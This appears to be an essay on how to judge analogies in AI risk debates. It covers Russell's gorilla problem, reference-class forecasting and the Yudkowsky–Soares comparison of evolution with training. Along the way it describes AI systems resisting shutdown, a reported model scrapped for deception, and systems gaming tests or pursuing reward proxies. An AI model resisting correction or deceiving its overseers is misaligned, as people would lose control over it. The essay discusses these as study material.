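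These accounts differ on how to judge an argument about AI that rests on a detailed match between natural selection and training. Under Gentner's original theory, the match itself counts in the argument's favour. Norton would give it no weight until somebody states a fact that covers both processes. Bartha would ask what produced the result in evolution and whether anything known about training rules out the same connection. If the argument passes, he concludes only that the hypothesis deserves investigation, whereas a well-established fact of the kind Norton requires could make the conclusion probable. The Antarctica example is a good reason not to rely on structure alone. The choice between Bartha and Norton matters less in practice, because both require us to examine how the source works.

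### Life on other planets and a painkiller

Thomas Reid argued that other planets might have inhabitants. Mill rejected the argument, but the philosopher Susan Stebbing, writing in 1933, found it "suggestive" because Reid claimed so little. Comparing it with an argument that succeeded makes it easier to see what Reid's lacks.

In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing synthetic compounds, similar in chemical structure to morphine, to see whether they relieved spasms. One of them, meperidine, made the tails of mice curve into an S, which researchers had previously seen only with morphine. Schaumann guessed that meperidine might also share morphine's narcotic effects. Tests on rats, rabbits, dogs and eventually people showed that it was an effective painkiller, and it became widely known as Demerol.

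A feature that occurs just as often without a property as with it is no evidence of that property, however many such features we collect. Reid had more similarities than Schaumann did, but lifeless bodies can have the same features. The Moon receives sunlight and turns on an axis, and nothing lives there. In contrast, only a known painkiller had ever produced the curved tail.

Schaumann also knew that a drug's chemical structure affects what it does in the body, so a resemblance in structure gave him reason to expect a resemblance in effects. Reid had no comparable knowledge of what makes a planet habitable.

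The case is also a useful test of Norton's view. Both drugs act on the same receptors in the brain, which researchers identified only in the 1970s. So Schaumann had a good reason to run his tests about forty years before anyone could state the fact that best explains why the analogy worked. Norton could reply that Schaumann only needed to know that drugs with similar structures often have similar effects. That seems right, and it means that a useful link can be fairly rough, though the argument still needs one.

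### Checking the conditions one by one

Bartha's two requirements can be turned into a procedure for arguments about AI:

1. Name what produced the result in the source.
2. List the conditions it needed.
3. Check whether each condition holds in the target.
4. For each difference, decide whether it blocks the link, weakens it, strengthens it or doesn't touch it.

The Antarctic lakes illustrate all four effects a difference can have. The microbes need the liquid water beneath the ice, so the inference would be blocked if Mars never had liquid water, whatever else Mars shared with Antarctica. Mars gets less than half as much sunlight as the Earth, which weakens the inference if the microbes live on light. The warmer climate of ancient Mars strengthens it, and the red colour of the rocks has no effect on it.

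Adding up the results would repeat the mistake of counting, because a single difference that blocks the inference outweighs any number of similarities. An unknown condition leaves the inference undecided and shouldn't be treated as a difference. If nobody knows whether Mars had liquid water, for example, the sensible response is to find out.

The first step is often the hardest, because people disagree about what produced the result in the source. A reader can then repeat the other steps for each explanation and see whether the prediction changes.

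### The gorilla problem

One of the best-known comparisons in the debate about AI is the gorilla problem, named by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. Russell says that about ten million years ago, the ancestors of today's gorillas accidentally created the lineage that led to humans, and now "their species has essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow" (quoted in *Generative AI in Cybersecurity*, 2024). He says that we don't want to be in the same position with superintelligent machines.

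Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, makes the argument without the gorilla analogy. He argues that our intelligence gives us power over other species and that we will build systems with superhuman intelligence, so we face the problem of keeping power over things more powerful than we are. Russell predicts that we will have this problem but doesn't say that we will fail to solve it.

Russell attributes humans' power over other species to intelligence. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, calls the argument "suggestive, but far from airtight". He points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, adds that elephants don't rule gnats. So greater intelligence alone has not been enough to give one species control over another.

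Grace thinks humans are powerful mainly because they share and accumulate discoveries and coordinate in large numbers. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in present-day America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. The difference comes from the intelligence of everyone who lived in the time between them. Within one society, clever people tend to earn more, but they don't dominate. Grace cites estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ.

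This explanation doesn't necessarily make AI less dangerous, because Grace guesses that AI systems will be better than people at absorbing what humanity knows and at coordinating. But it changes what we should expect from a single system. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann working on it. A single machine somewhat smarter than a person shouldn't be able to match a whole society, although a very large number of such machines might.

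The following table includes both explanations and applies the third and fourth steps.

| In the source | In the target | Effect on the link |
|---|---|---|
| Humans plan, learn and communicate far better than gorillas | AI systems already surpass people at some tasks, and the argument assumes nearly all | None, if AI gets that far |
| Humans pool knowledge and coordinate in large groups | AI systems can learn from what people have written and may be able to coordinate better | None, or strengthens it |
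| Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, and nobody can copy a brain | Chips run at billions of cycles a second, and copying software is easy | Strengthens it |
| Humans control land, tools and weapons | People own the computers and decide what AI systems may do | Weakens it for as long as people keep this control |
| Gorillas' ancestors did nothing to steer human evolution | People choose how to train AI systems, and can test and retrain them | Weakens it, and would block it if the steering were reliable |
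| Gorillas can't foresee what humans will do to them | People can see the problem coming and prepare | Weakens it |
| Humans pursue aims of their own, some of which destroy gorillas' habitat | Depends on what aims AI systems have | Undecided |
| Humans and gorillas are related | Humans and AI systems are not | Doesn't touch it |

The row about steering matters most to Carlsmith. AI developers choose the data, the training method and the moment of release, while the gorillas' ancestors produced the human lineage only by having descendants. Russell's wording makes this difference easy to overlook, because he says the ancestors "created" the human lineage. Carlsmith treats whether the developers' control will be good enough as a further question, and he finds the comparison between evolution and machine learning rather sobering on that point.

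One form of control is the off switch. Russell argues in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* that it won't help, because a superintelligent system pursuing an objective will see that it would fail if someone switched it off, and will act to prevent this. If he is right, people could lose the control in the table just when they needed it. But he assumes that the system will pursue an objective that persistently, and no fact about gorillas supports this assumption.

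### What the comparison leaves open about goals

The gorilla problem needs premises about goals in two places. One premise is that AI systems will have goals. Russell defines power as the ability to achieve one's objectives regardless of what others want or do, so a system that pursues nothing has no power over anyone, however well it answers questions. People might still come to depend on such a system, as they depend on the electricity grid, but gorillas depend on us in a different way.

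The other question is which goals the systems will have. Some human goals conflict with gorillas' needs, as when people clear forests for farms and mines. But humans also protect gorillas in reserves, and mountain gorillas have grown in number since the 1980s under this protection. Both groups of gorillas depend on human choices, so a species that depends on a more powerful one can do badly or fairly well, although most people would dislike such dependence either way.

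Writers who predict disaster generally supply these premises separately. Russell argues that people can't specify their objectives completely and correctly, so a capable machine that pursues a fixed objective will probably come into conflict with them. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* lists three conditions that must all hold: a system at least as smart as the smartest human in every domain, a goal that almost everybody would object to, and resistance to having that goal changed or being shut down. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) expect superintelligence to cause human extinction if developers build it with anything like current methods, but even they argue separately, in *The Problem*, that it will have goals and that those goals will be the wrong ones.

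Evidence for these premises has to come from AI itself. For example, The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible* reports that OpenAI scrapped the model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed it to be deceptive and otherwise misaligned. This supports the claim that training can produce dispositions developers don't want. It also supports the row about steering, because OpenAI found the problem and didn't release the model.

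Brock (2026), in *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument*, objects that the gorilla analogy depicts helplessness without establishing which capacities would make us helpless. He wants speakers to say what the machine can do and how that would give it power over people who may oppose it. This is a fair objection to anyone who offers only the analogy. It applies less to Russell, who explains how a conflict could arise, though even he says little about the accumulated knowledge and coordination that made humans powerful.

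The comparison with apes supports a limited conclusion. Superior planning, together with pooled knowledge and control of resources, has made one species' survival depend on another. If AI systems acquired all three, along with aims of their own, people would have good reason to worry about keeping control. We can't infer from the comparison how likely this is or how the systems would treat us. After listing his objections to the comparison, Carlsmith argued for the same worry from six other premises and estimated about a 5% chance of existential catastrophe by 2070, which he later raised to more than 10%.

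### When "AI is different" is a good reply

Carlsmith's point about steering is one version of a very common reply, that AI differs from whatever someone has compared it with. People on every side of the debate use this reply. Optimists say AI differs from gorillas and chimpanzees because we build it, and pessimists say it differs from earlier technologies because it will be smarter than we are.

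Some critics complain that pessimists can dismiss any precedent by replying that superintelligence would be different. Pessimists can say that a superintelligent technology would find a way around the delays that slowed the spread of past ones, and that any good behavior by present AI systems isn't evidence about superintelligence because it is a different kind of thing. Since nobody has specified the future system in detail, the critics argue, pessimists can claim it differs from any precedent in whatever way their argument requires, and no observation could then count against their prediction.

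An objection to an analogy is good when it names a difference between the two cases and shows that the difference changes the conclusion. The AI researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about superhuman AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Stuart Russell answered that nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, whereas companies and governments already devote enormous resources to making AI more capable. This difference matters because Ng's comparison is reassuring only if nobody is working towards superhuman AI.

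Some people argue that superhuman AI is no cause for concern because calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and never took over the world. Russell was less careful with this comparison, listing it among arguments that "hardly merit refutation" without refuting it. But it is easy to refute, because a calculator has no model of the world and doesn't plan or pursue aims, and the table above lists planning and aims among the things that gave humans power. Calculators are therefore weak evidence about systems that plan and pursue aims.

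The reply that "AI is different" often answers only part of an argument from precedent. Suppose someone predicts that AI will be slow to produce new medicines because medicines have always taken years to develop. Some of that time is spent thinking of compounds to test, and AI could shorten it. Some is spent watching what happens to patients, and a trial that follows people for five years takes five years however capable its designers are. The reply undermines the precedent for the first part but not for the second, unless someone can also explain how to do without the five years.

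Grace tests the usual argument that AI will lead to catastrophe by replacing "AI system" with "corporation". Corporations pursue goals, these goals differ from humanity's, and a large corporation can do things that no individual can. The argument then seems to predict that corporations will take the future away from us, which few people believe. One might answer that corporations consist of people who can rein them in, or that they aren't smart or coherent enough. Grace responds that the original argument has to mention these differences if it depends on them. It then applies only to AI systems that are much smarter and more coherent than a corporation and that people can't rein in from the inside, and its supporters have to show that developers will build such systems.

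Defenders of the pessimists reasonably answer the general complaint by saying that AI has a fairly clear way to do all of a person's mental work, which electricity and television lacked, so the history of those technologies is poor evidence about whether AI will do it. For a question such as whether machines could disempower humanity, there may be no suitable precedent, and people have to reason from concepts. The critics respond that economists still disagree about how much the internet added to GDP, even with the records available, so we should distrust armchair predictions about a system that nobody has seen. That is a good reason to be less confident, but it applies equally to predictions that everything will be fine.

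### Hanson on abstraction

The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Abstraction, Not Analogy* that we can learn about future systems from the past, even though any future system will differ in some details from everything before it. An abstraction keeps some details of a thing and ignores others, so we can compare things that are otherwise different. In his view, the choice of abstraction matters more than whether a similarity is "deep" or "on the surface".

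His example is a hammer. How hard it hits depends on its length, the mass of its head and how much energy it loses in recoil. Its length and conductivity are enough to explain why nobody should hold it up in a lightning storm. We judge it as a wall decoration by its texture and colour. If a hammer and a mask have similar colours, that similarity matters for decorating a wall but not for carrying them in a toolbox. This is a problem for any theory that ranks similarities without reference to what we want to predict, and it fits Bartha's insistence on finding the link first.

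Hanson wrote this in a debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who had attacked arguments that rest on analogies between AI and the brain. Hanson preferred abstractions from the study of innovation and economic growth, in which the arrivals of humans, farming and industry are earlier cases of the same kind of change. Yudkowsky preferred to describe all of this in terms of optimisation. But calling something an abstraction doesn't show that it suits the question, and Hanson accepts that he and Yudkowsky had to settle which abstractions did.

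We can choose between abstractions by testing them on cases where we know the outcome. We could describe humans and gorillas as a more intelligent species and a less intelligent one, and predict that the more intelligent species will control the other. That holds for humans and gorillas, but chimpanzees don't control mice. We could also describe humans as a species that accumulates knowledge over generations and gorillas as one that does so much less. This description fits the mice, the gnats and the Stone Age genius. It also explains why, as Carlsmith notes, a human without education or tools would probably fare worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. On the second description, forecasts about AI should depend less on how one system scores on intelligence tests and more on how many systems there are, whether they can build on each other's work, and what people allow them to own and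 operate.

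## How much an analogy is worth, and what is left when it fails

Two people can agree that an analogy is flawed, yet one drops the conclusion while the other still believes it almost as firmly as before. Both may be reasonable, because how much the flaw matters depends on what else each of them knows.

### A small probability model

Students who cram for an exam often pass it and then can't use what they learned. Suppose a new AI system scores well on a test of office work, and somebody predicts, by comparing it with such students, that it will do much worse in a real office. Call this conclusion C. Let M be the claim that the shared mechanism operates in the target. Here M means that the system scored well by learning the peculiarities of the test, as a crammer does. M is either true or false, so

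P(C) = P(M) × P(C | M) + P(not M) × P(C | not M)

P(C | M) is the probability that the system will disappoint if it crammed, and P(C | not M) is the probability that it will disappoint if it didn't cram.

Suppose we first think the system is as likely as not to have crammed, so P(M) is 0.5. Then we learn of a relevant difference. Students usually have past papers to study, but the testers wrote these questions after the system's training had ended and kept them secret. The system might still have picked up habits from older tests, so P(M) falls to 0.1 rather than to zero.

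The table shows what happens to the conclusion for two readers. One has little reason besides the comparison to expect trouble. The other also knows that the tasks in the test were tidy and took an hour, while real office work involves missing files and can last for weeks. Even a system that had never crammed could fail at such work.

| | Reader who relies on the comparison | Reader who also knows about offices |
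|---|---|---|
| P(C \| M) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| P(C \| not M) | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| P(C) while P(M) is 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| P(C) once P(M) is 0.1 | 0.26 | 0.71 |

The 0.26, for example, is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2. Both readers heard the same analogy and learned of the same flaw, but the one who relied on the comparison loses almost half of the original confidence, so that reader's conclusion depended on the analogy. For the reader who knows about offices, the analogy was close to an illustration.

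Since P(not M) is 1 − P(M), we can rearrange the formula to show how much a difference matters. If learning of it changes only P(M), then

change in P(C) = [P(C | M) − P(C | not M)] × change in P(M)

The bracket measures how much the conclusion depends on the mechanism. It is 0.6 for one reader and 0.1 for the other, so a fall of 0.4 in P(M) lowers P(C) by 0.24 for the first and 0.04 for the second. If the bracket is zero, the comparison is only an illustration. It can also be negative, as in Hinton's example of a mother and baby, which counted against his own worry about control.

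To use this in an argument, we can ask the person who drew the analogy how likely the conclusion would be if the comparison were completely wrong. The answer is P(C | not M), which quantifies the result of the removal test. We can also use it to locate a disagreement. If two people agree about M but one puts P(C | not M) at 0.2 and the other at 0.7, they should discuss offices rather than students.

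### What the model assumes

The model fits analogies that transfer a mechanism. It doesn't fit possibility claims, which need only one true example, or parity arguments, which are about how to treat two cases. It also treats M as all or nothing, but a real system might have crammed for a third of the test. The probabilities are guesses I chose for easy arithmetic.

The assumption most likely to fail is that a difference changes only P(M), because some differences are also direct evidence against C. Suppose the testers took their secret questions from the records of real offices, with the missing files and the tasks that last for weeks. The system still could not have crammed for them, so P(M) is 0.1. But it has now coped with the things that made the second reader expect trouble, so P(C | not M) might fall from 0.7 to 0.3. P(C) is then 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.3, or 0.35. That is a fall of 0.40,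 whereas the short formula gives a fall of 0.04.

We can spot such a difference by asking whether it would still matter to somebody already certain that the system hadn't crammed. That person wouldn't care whether the questions were secret, but would still care that they came from real offices.

People who notice that a comparison is weak often add more comparisons, but three analogies that share a mechanism support a conclusion much less than three independent reasons would. For example, someone who has compared gaming a test to cramming might add that a call centre may hang up on difficult callers to shorten its average call, and that a police force may reclassify crimes to meet a target. These cases suggest that gaming a measure is common. But they work by the same mechanism as cramming, so a fact that rules out gaming in this test counts against all three analogies at once.

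### Base rates and the choice of class

A forecaster who knows nothing about the mechanism can still count how often something happened in similar cases. Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, retell a story about the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who worked with a small team on a new curriculum for Israeli high schools. The members estimated that they would need between 18 and 30 months to prepare a proposal for the Ministry of Education. Kahneman then asked an experienced member to think of similar projects. The man recalled that about 40% of the teams had given up and that none of the others had finished in under seven years. Kahneman's team took eight years. The man had known about the other teams when he made his own estimate, but he hadn't taken them into account.

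A single case, even a closely matched one, is a poor substitute for counting outcomes across many cases. The US Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery in Eastport, Maine, by comparing it only with Milford Haven in Wales, which officials considered the most similar site. Two researchers pointed out in 1986 that Milford Haven had not been operating long enough to show that it was safe, and in 1996 the supertanker Sea Empress ran aground nearby and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil. Even without the accident, a short clean record would have been weak evidence of safety, because a port that has a large spill once in twenty years on average still has about a 60% chance of going ten years without one.

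Green and Armstrong suspect that people who use analogies without a method stop looking once they find one that supports their forecast. A vivid disaster can mislead just as a clean record can, because a spill makes the news and a year without one at another port does not.

Kahneman's colleague had an obvious class to use. More often, a forecaster has to choose between a narrow class, whose few members closely resemble the new case, and a broad one with many members that resemble it less. The features that define the class should plausibly affect the outcome. It also helps to write the definition down before looking up how the cases turned out, since it is easy to find a reason to leave out an inconvenient case afterwards.

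Even careful people disagree about how much an analogy is worth. *Can a war cause human extinction* uses data on past wars to estimate the risk. A critic objected that about a third of the data came from before 1900, when no war could have spread over three or four continents as the Second World War did. (The Seven Years' War arguably had.) The critic also wanted to count deaths per war, as scholars of international relations usually do, rather than the share of the world's population killed by wars each year. The author replied that the annual share was relevant to extinction. The choice of unit alone can change the answer. A war that kills five million people over ten years is one case above a million if we count wars, but ten cases of about half a million if we count years.

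### Reference class tennis

With AI, the rival reference classes differ more. One person counts advanced AI among new technologies, very few of which have escaped their makers' control. Another counts it among arrivals of a more capable species, which often went badly for less capable ones. Each can keep answering the other's class with a new one, which people in these debates call *reference class tennis*. Choosing between the classes may be as hard as answering the original question.

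*Multitudinous outside views*, written by a "superforecaster", predicts that a dozen AI researchers would supply at least a dozen reference classes for progress in AI, and advises consulting many classes instead of looking for the correct one. Suppose three defensible classes give probabilities of 5%, 20% and 50%. Equal weights give 25%, but somebody who trusts them in the ratio 6 to 3 to 1 gets 14%. Averaging doesn't remove the disagreement, but it stops anybody from quietly giving one class all the weight. Consulting several classes may also show that the disagreement doesn't matter. If a precaution would be worth taking even at 5%, nobody has to settle which class is best first.

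Forecasters call an estimate from a reference class an "outside view" and one from the details of the case an "inside view". A commenter on *Contrarianism and reference class forecasting* estimated that even a fairly bad reference class is far more reliable than the best inside view we can realistically expect, because people are bad at reasoning from details. That was true of Kahneman's team. Yudkowsky accepted in 2008 that the outside view works for predicting when you will finish your Christmas shopping, because this year's shopping comes from the same process as last year's. He thought it became unreliable when the new case differed more from past ones, especially if the forecaster had a motive for preferring one reference class.

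Results from forecasting tournaments support the outside view on ordinary political questions, such as whether Russia would test a missile by a certain date. Training that covered base rates and took up to an hour improved volunteers' accuracy scores by 6% to 12%. Of the ten principles taught in the final year, only the use of comparison classes had a statistically significant association with better scores. But missile tests have happened many times, so forecasting them is more like forecasting Christmas shopping than forecasting the arrival of superhuman AI.

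### Green and Armstrong's experiment

Green and Armstrong's *Structured analogies for forecasting* (2007) tested whether experts forecast better when they use analogies methodically. Green and Armstrong described eight real conflicts, each in two pages or less, and disguised those the experts might have recognised. In one, a country threatened to bomb its upstream neighbour's new dam. In another, artists occupied a gallery to demand money from the government. Experts on conflict or forecasting had to pick the outcome of a conflict from three to six options.

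Some experts used only their judgement. Others first listed as many similar conflicts as they could and noted how each was like and unlike the new one. They rated each conflict's similarity from 0 to 10 and marked the option closest to its outcome. The researchers then followed a fixed rule, using the outcome of the analogy the expert had rated most similar as the forecast.

| Source of the forecast | Average accuracy over the conflicts |
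|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 28% |
| Experts' unaided judgement | 32% |
| Structured analogies, all experts who had any | 46% |
| Experts with only one analogy | 38% |
| Experts with two or more | 56% |
| Two or more, with direct experience of the closest | 60% |

Structured analogies did better in seven of the eight conflicts. Accuracy rose most in the dam conflict, from 50% to 92%, and fell only in a nurses' pay dispute, from 73% to 57%.

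Adding analogies does not necessarily improve a forecast. When Green and Armstrong pooled all 210 analogies and chose the most common outcome for each conflict, accuracy was only 40%. Perhaps experts who could recall several similar conflicts knew more, and their closest analogy was better for that reason. The experts also made their own forecasts after rating their analogies. In 22 cases these forecasts contradicted the analogies, and only 25% of them were right, compared with 45% for the rule.

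The study's design leaves some doubt about the size of the effect. The researchers did not assign experts to the methods at random. They also counted 44 forecasts as unaided judgement because the experts had tried to think of an analogy and failed. Those forecasts were slightly more accurate than the other unaided ones, so including them didn't make unaided judgement look worse. But the analogies group was then left with only experts who knew of at least one similar conflict.

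Later tests have been less encouraging. Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues (2014), in *Relative performance of methods for forecasting Special Events*, recruited 55 experts to forecast the results of two government schemes, a laptop subsidy for students and internet-safety training for parents. Twenty used unaided judgement, and another twenty listed and rated analogies before making their own forecasts. The average error was 95% without analogies and 87% with them, but all of that gain came from one question, about how many weeks the laptop scheme would take to reach half of the eligible students. Across the other four questions, the average error was about 65% without analogies and 72% with them.

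The best result in that study came from five experts who discussed their analogies over dinner and cut the average error to 43%. They were all highly experienced, and there was only one such group, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the discussion.

Litsiou, Polychronakis and Karami, in *Relative performance of judgemental methods for forecasting the success of megaprojects*, asked business students how many of its scientific objectives a disguised space mission would achieve, with five possible answers. Unaided, 22.6% of the students were right. When they used analogies two days later, 27.3% were right, but fewer students took part, and both percentages correspond to about twelve correct answers. Groups were right 57.1% of the time, but they met a week after the first attempt and had internet access.

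Together, the experiments give modest support to listing several past cases and recording how they turned out before making a forecast. But people in all of the experiments could look back on strikes, subsidies or space missions that had happened, while someone forecasting the effects of superhuman AI has no past cases of it to list.

### When direct evidence swamps an analogy

Reference classes are most useful when we know little about the case itself. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* illustrates this with casualties in war. Most wars have fewer than a million casualties, so it is reasonable to expect fewer than a million in the next war, perhaps after adjusting for modern weapons. But it would be absurd to infer from this that the Russo-Ukrainian war has had fewer than a million, because people have been counting its dead and wounded. By mid-2025, the British government's estimate for Russia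 alone had reached about a million.

The count matters much more than the class, which is easier to see with odds. Suppose 95% of wars stay below a million casualties, so the odds that a given war exceeds a million are 1 to 19. We then obtain hospital and burial records that would be 1,000 times as likely if the war had exceeded a million as if it had not. Multiplying the odds by 1,000 gives 1,000 to 19, a probability of about 98%. If we had chosen a class in which 99% of wars stay below a million, the probability would still be about 91%, so a long dispute over the right class would have been mostly wasted.

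Direct evidence is sometimes weaker. A rumour that is only three times as likely if the war has exceeded a million raises the probability from 5% to about 14%, so the choice of class still matters a great deal.

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* applies the example to AI. It argues that broad analogies may have been a reasonable part of a best guess in 2005, but that we can now observe how trained systems behave in situations that differ from their training, and even poor evidence of this kind is much better than the analogies.

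This is persuasive for systems that exist. Forecasting a system that a company might build in ten years is more like forecasting the next war. Tests of today's systems are then evidence from a reference class, and the forecaster has to judge which of their features will carry over. Today's systems are still far more similar to the future one than chimpanzees or gorillas are, so the tests should usually count for more.

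### Four outcomes when an analogy fails

When an analogy fails, the argument's conclusion can stay the same, become narrower, return to the probability it had before the analogy, or be reversed. The AI system with the high test score can illustrate all four outcomes.

Suppose someone has tried the system in a hundred offices and seen it struggle in eighty. They may say it "crammed for the test" and be wrong, because the questions were secret. The trials would still support the prediction that it will struggle in other offices.

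If half of the test came from old papers and half from secret questions, the comparison with crammers fails only for the secret questions, and the conclusion narrows to the skills that the old papers covered. A conclusion can also be weakened from "will" to "can". *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, for example, accepts natural selection as an example of what can happen but not as evidence of what is likely.

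When an analogy fails, the conclusion should return to its earlier probability if only the analogy had raised it. Suppose a reader gave a probability of 0.1 to M, that the system crammed, and 0.26 to the conclusion C, then heard the comparison with crammers and raised both to 0.5. If a critic shows that the comparison was no reason to suspect cramming, the reader should go back to 0.26 for C. Proof that the system did not cram would reduce P(M) to zero and P(C) to 0.20, because it would rule out the mechanism instead of only removing a reason to believe in it.

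A bad argument for a claim isn't by itself evidence that the claim is false, though people often treat it that way. It can be weak evidence if many able people have looked hard for a good argument and found only bad ones, but a flaw in one analogy doesn't show that anyone has looked hard.

Reversing the conclusion requires a new fact that supports the opposite. For example, if the testers drew their questions from the hardest tenth of real office work, a high score is a reason to expect the system to do better in an ordinary office than on the test. Someone who had never heard the comparison with students could draw the same conclusion from that fact.

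### Yudkowsky on neural networks and the brain

In his 2008 essay *Failure By Analogy*, Yudkowsky criticized people who expected neural networks to become intelligent because they resembled the brain. Neural networks consist of many simple connected units, and training adjusts the connections. Yudkowsky thought the likeness was superficial and pointed out that earthworms have neurons too. He compared the reasoning to that of an alchemist who puts a yellow glaze on lead and expects gold. He also applied what amounts to the removal test by challenging the builders of such networks to explain, without mentioning the brain, why their design would think.

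Neural networks later worked, and the leading AI systems, which can hold conversations and write software, all use them. Critics treat Yudkowsky's essays from that year as a serious misprediction, while defenders reply that he was criticising an argument, not making a forecast.

In the model, C is the claim that neural networks can become generally intelligent, and M is the claim that they share whatever makes brains intelligent. The earthworm shows that having neurons isn't enough. That removes one reason for believing M, but it isn't evidence that a larger network with better training would fail. His criticism should have returned C to the probability it had without the comparison. Researchers with other reasons for confidence, such as the networks that were already reading handwritten cheques in the 1990s, could have accepted the criticism and continued their work.

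The later success doesn't show that the inference he attacked was a good one, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion. His defenders add that the networks became capable through training on enormous amounts of data. The same network trained only on chess would look just as much like a brain but couldn't hold a conversation.

Yudkowsky went beyond criticising the inference when he said that nobody could expect a neural network to think unless it was as similar to human brains as they are to each other. His defenders take him to mean that, without that degree of similarity, a network's likeness to the brain is not by itself a reason for confidence that it will think. But as a condition for success, the claim is false, as his own example of the airplane shows. Airplanes fly, though they are much less similar to birds than birds are to each other.

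In another essay that year, he argued that it is hard to build a flying machine without a concept of lift, and he listed running advanced neural networks on powerful computers as one way people convince themselves that they can build AI without understanding intelligence. Critics reply that the Montgolfier brothers built a working hot-air balloon while believing that smoke lifted it. AI developers have similarly built capable systems by experiment, and they still only partly understand how those systems work inside.

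The analogy to brains may also have been more useful than Yudkowsky allowed, as a source of ideas to test. He wrote that the Wright brothers took no account of birds in their final calculations. Critics reply that the brothers copied their method of control, twisting the wings, from birds. Both claims can be true, since the brothers could have got the idea from watching birds and then confirmed that it worked by flying gliders.

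So his criticism of the inference was sound, but the expectation that neural networks would fail without a theory of intelligence was wrong. His essays encouraged that expectation, whether or not he held it firmly. How much this should count against him as a forecaster depends on how likely he thought neural networks were to succeed. If one forecaster had given them a 10% chance and another 50%, their success would be a reason to increase our trust in the second relative to the first by a factor of five. He didn't state a probability, so his critics and defenders are left to argue about his tone.

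## Natural selection and the training of AI

In 2008, Yudkowsky criticised people for expecting neural networks to think because they resembled brains. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make a different biological comparison, between evolution and the training of AI. Natural selection favoured whatever led to more surviving descendants, yet people want many other things, and they use contraception. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that, similarly, an AI system trained towards a goal may not want that goal.

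*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, on the book's website, begins with squirrels. A squirrel hides nuts because it feels driven to, probably without any idea that winter is coming. Planning for winter would take a much more sophisticated brain, and squirrels had to survive in the meantime, so selection kept the instinct. Human appetites have a similar history. Our ancestors had to eat long before anyone understood nutrition, and a taste for sugar could evolve more easily than an innate concept of healthy food. Sweetness was a *proxy* for nutrition, meaning something that usually went along with it. Once people could make whatever food they liked, they invented sucralose, which tastes sweet and provides no energy.

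AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) explains the parallel with AI. Developers can't directly install a wish to help people, so they reward outward signs of helpfulness, such as a user's approval. A system that came to want those signs might behave well as long as helping was the easiest way to get them. With more power, it might drug people to make them express happiness.

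### How gradient descent works

A neural network contains billions of adjustable numbers, its *parameters*, which determine how it turns an input into an output. They start out random. To train a language model, a program feeds the network a passage of text, and the network assigns a probability to each word that might come next. The program measures the error, which is large if the network gave the actual next word a low probability. For every parameter, the program calculates whether a slight increase would raise or lower the error, then adjusts the parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Training repeats this process, called *gradient descent*, many times.

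Suppose a network has a single parameter, *w*, by which it multiplies its input. For an input of 2, the right answer is 6. If *w* starts at 1, the network answers 2, and the squared error is (2 − 6)² = 16. The slope of the error with respect to *w* is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16, so increasing *w* lowers the error. With a step size of 0.05, *w* rises by 0.05 × 16 = 0.8, to 1.8. The answer becomes 3.6, and the error falls to 5.76. Further steps bring *w* close to 3.

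Developers usually then use reinforcement learning, in which the network attempts tasks, a scoring system rates the attempts, and further adjustments make high-scoring behaviour more likely. No one chooses the network's internal workings in either stage.

In natural selection, organisms vary, some leave more descendants than others, and their genes become more common. Unlike AI training, this involves no calculation of slopes. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the two processes because both keep whatever inner workings produce the favored outward results.

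### Three conclusions and an argument without evolution

People draw conclusions of very different strength from this comparison. The most modest is that an AI system can end up wanting something other than what its training rewarded. A stronger one is that this mismatch is likely. The book concludes that it is nearly certain and would be fatal. *IABIED Book Review* quotes the book's claim that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die."

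Soares himself has asked for more separation of this kind. In an earlier essay, *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, he said he hoped it was uncontroversial that people don't try to maximise the spread of their genes. He also believed that an AI that valued goodness only as loosely as people value their genes would produce a bad future, but he thought that claim was more open to argument.

The argument can also be made without mentioning evolution. Good results in training do not show how a system achieves them, so its behaviour in new conditions is uncertain. Suppose a network has learned to produce the sequence 2, 4, 8. It could be doubling each number or using the formula *n*² − *n* + 2. Both rules fit so far, but the next number is 16 under the first and 14 under the second. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point about training data that fits both a system that does what helps people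 and one that does what makes people say it helped.

This version supports uncertainty rather than a prediction of failure. Training doesn't pick at random among the rules that fit the data. In the dialogue *The Standard Analogy*, one character points out that networks are biased towards simple rules, much as most people would bet on 16. The simplest rule might be the one the developers wanted in some cases and not in others.

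We can now see which conclusions depend on the comparison with evolution.

| Conclusion | What natural selection contributes | What is left if the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|
| A mismatch can occur | One real example | The same conclusion, because AI systems now provide examples |
| A mismatch is likely | A mechanism, if training shares it | Uncertainty about new conditions, plus whatever tests of AI show |
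| A mismatch is nearly certain and fatal | Little, since one case can't show near-certainty | Separate premises about how powerful and persistent AI will be, and how few goals would leave room for people |

So the analogy's failure would weaken the middle conclusion most. The strongest conclusion depends on so many other premises that even a perfect match between evolution and training wouldn't establish it.

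### Whether evolution is an example of failure

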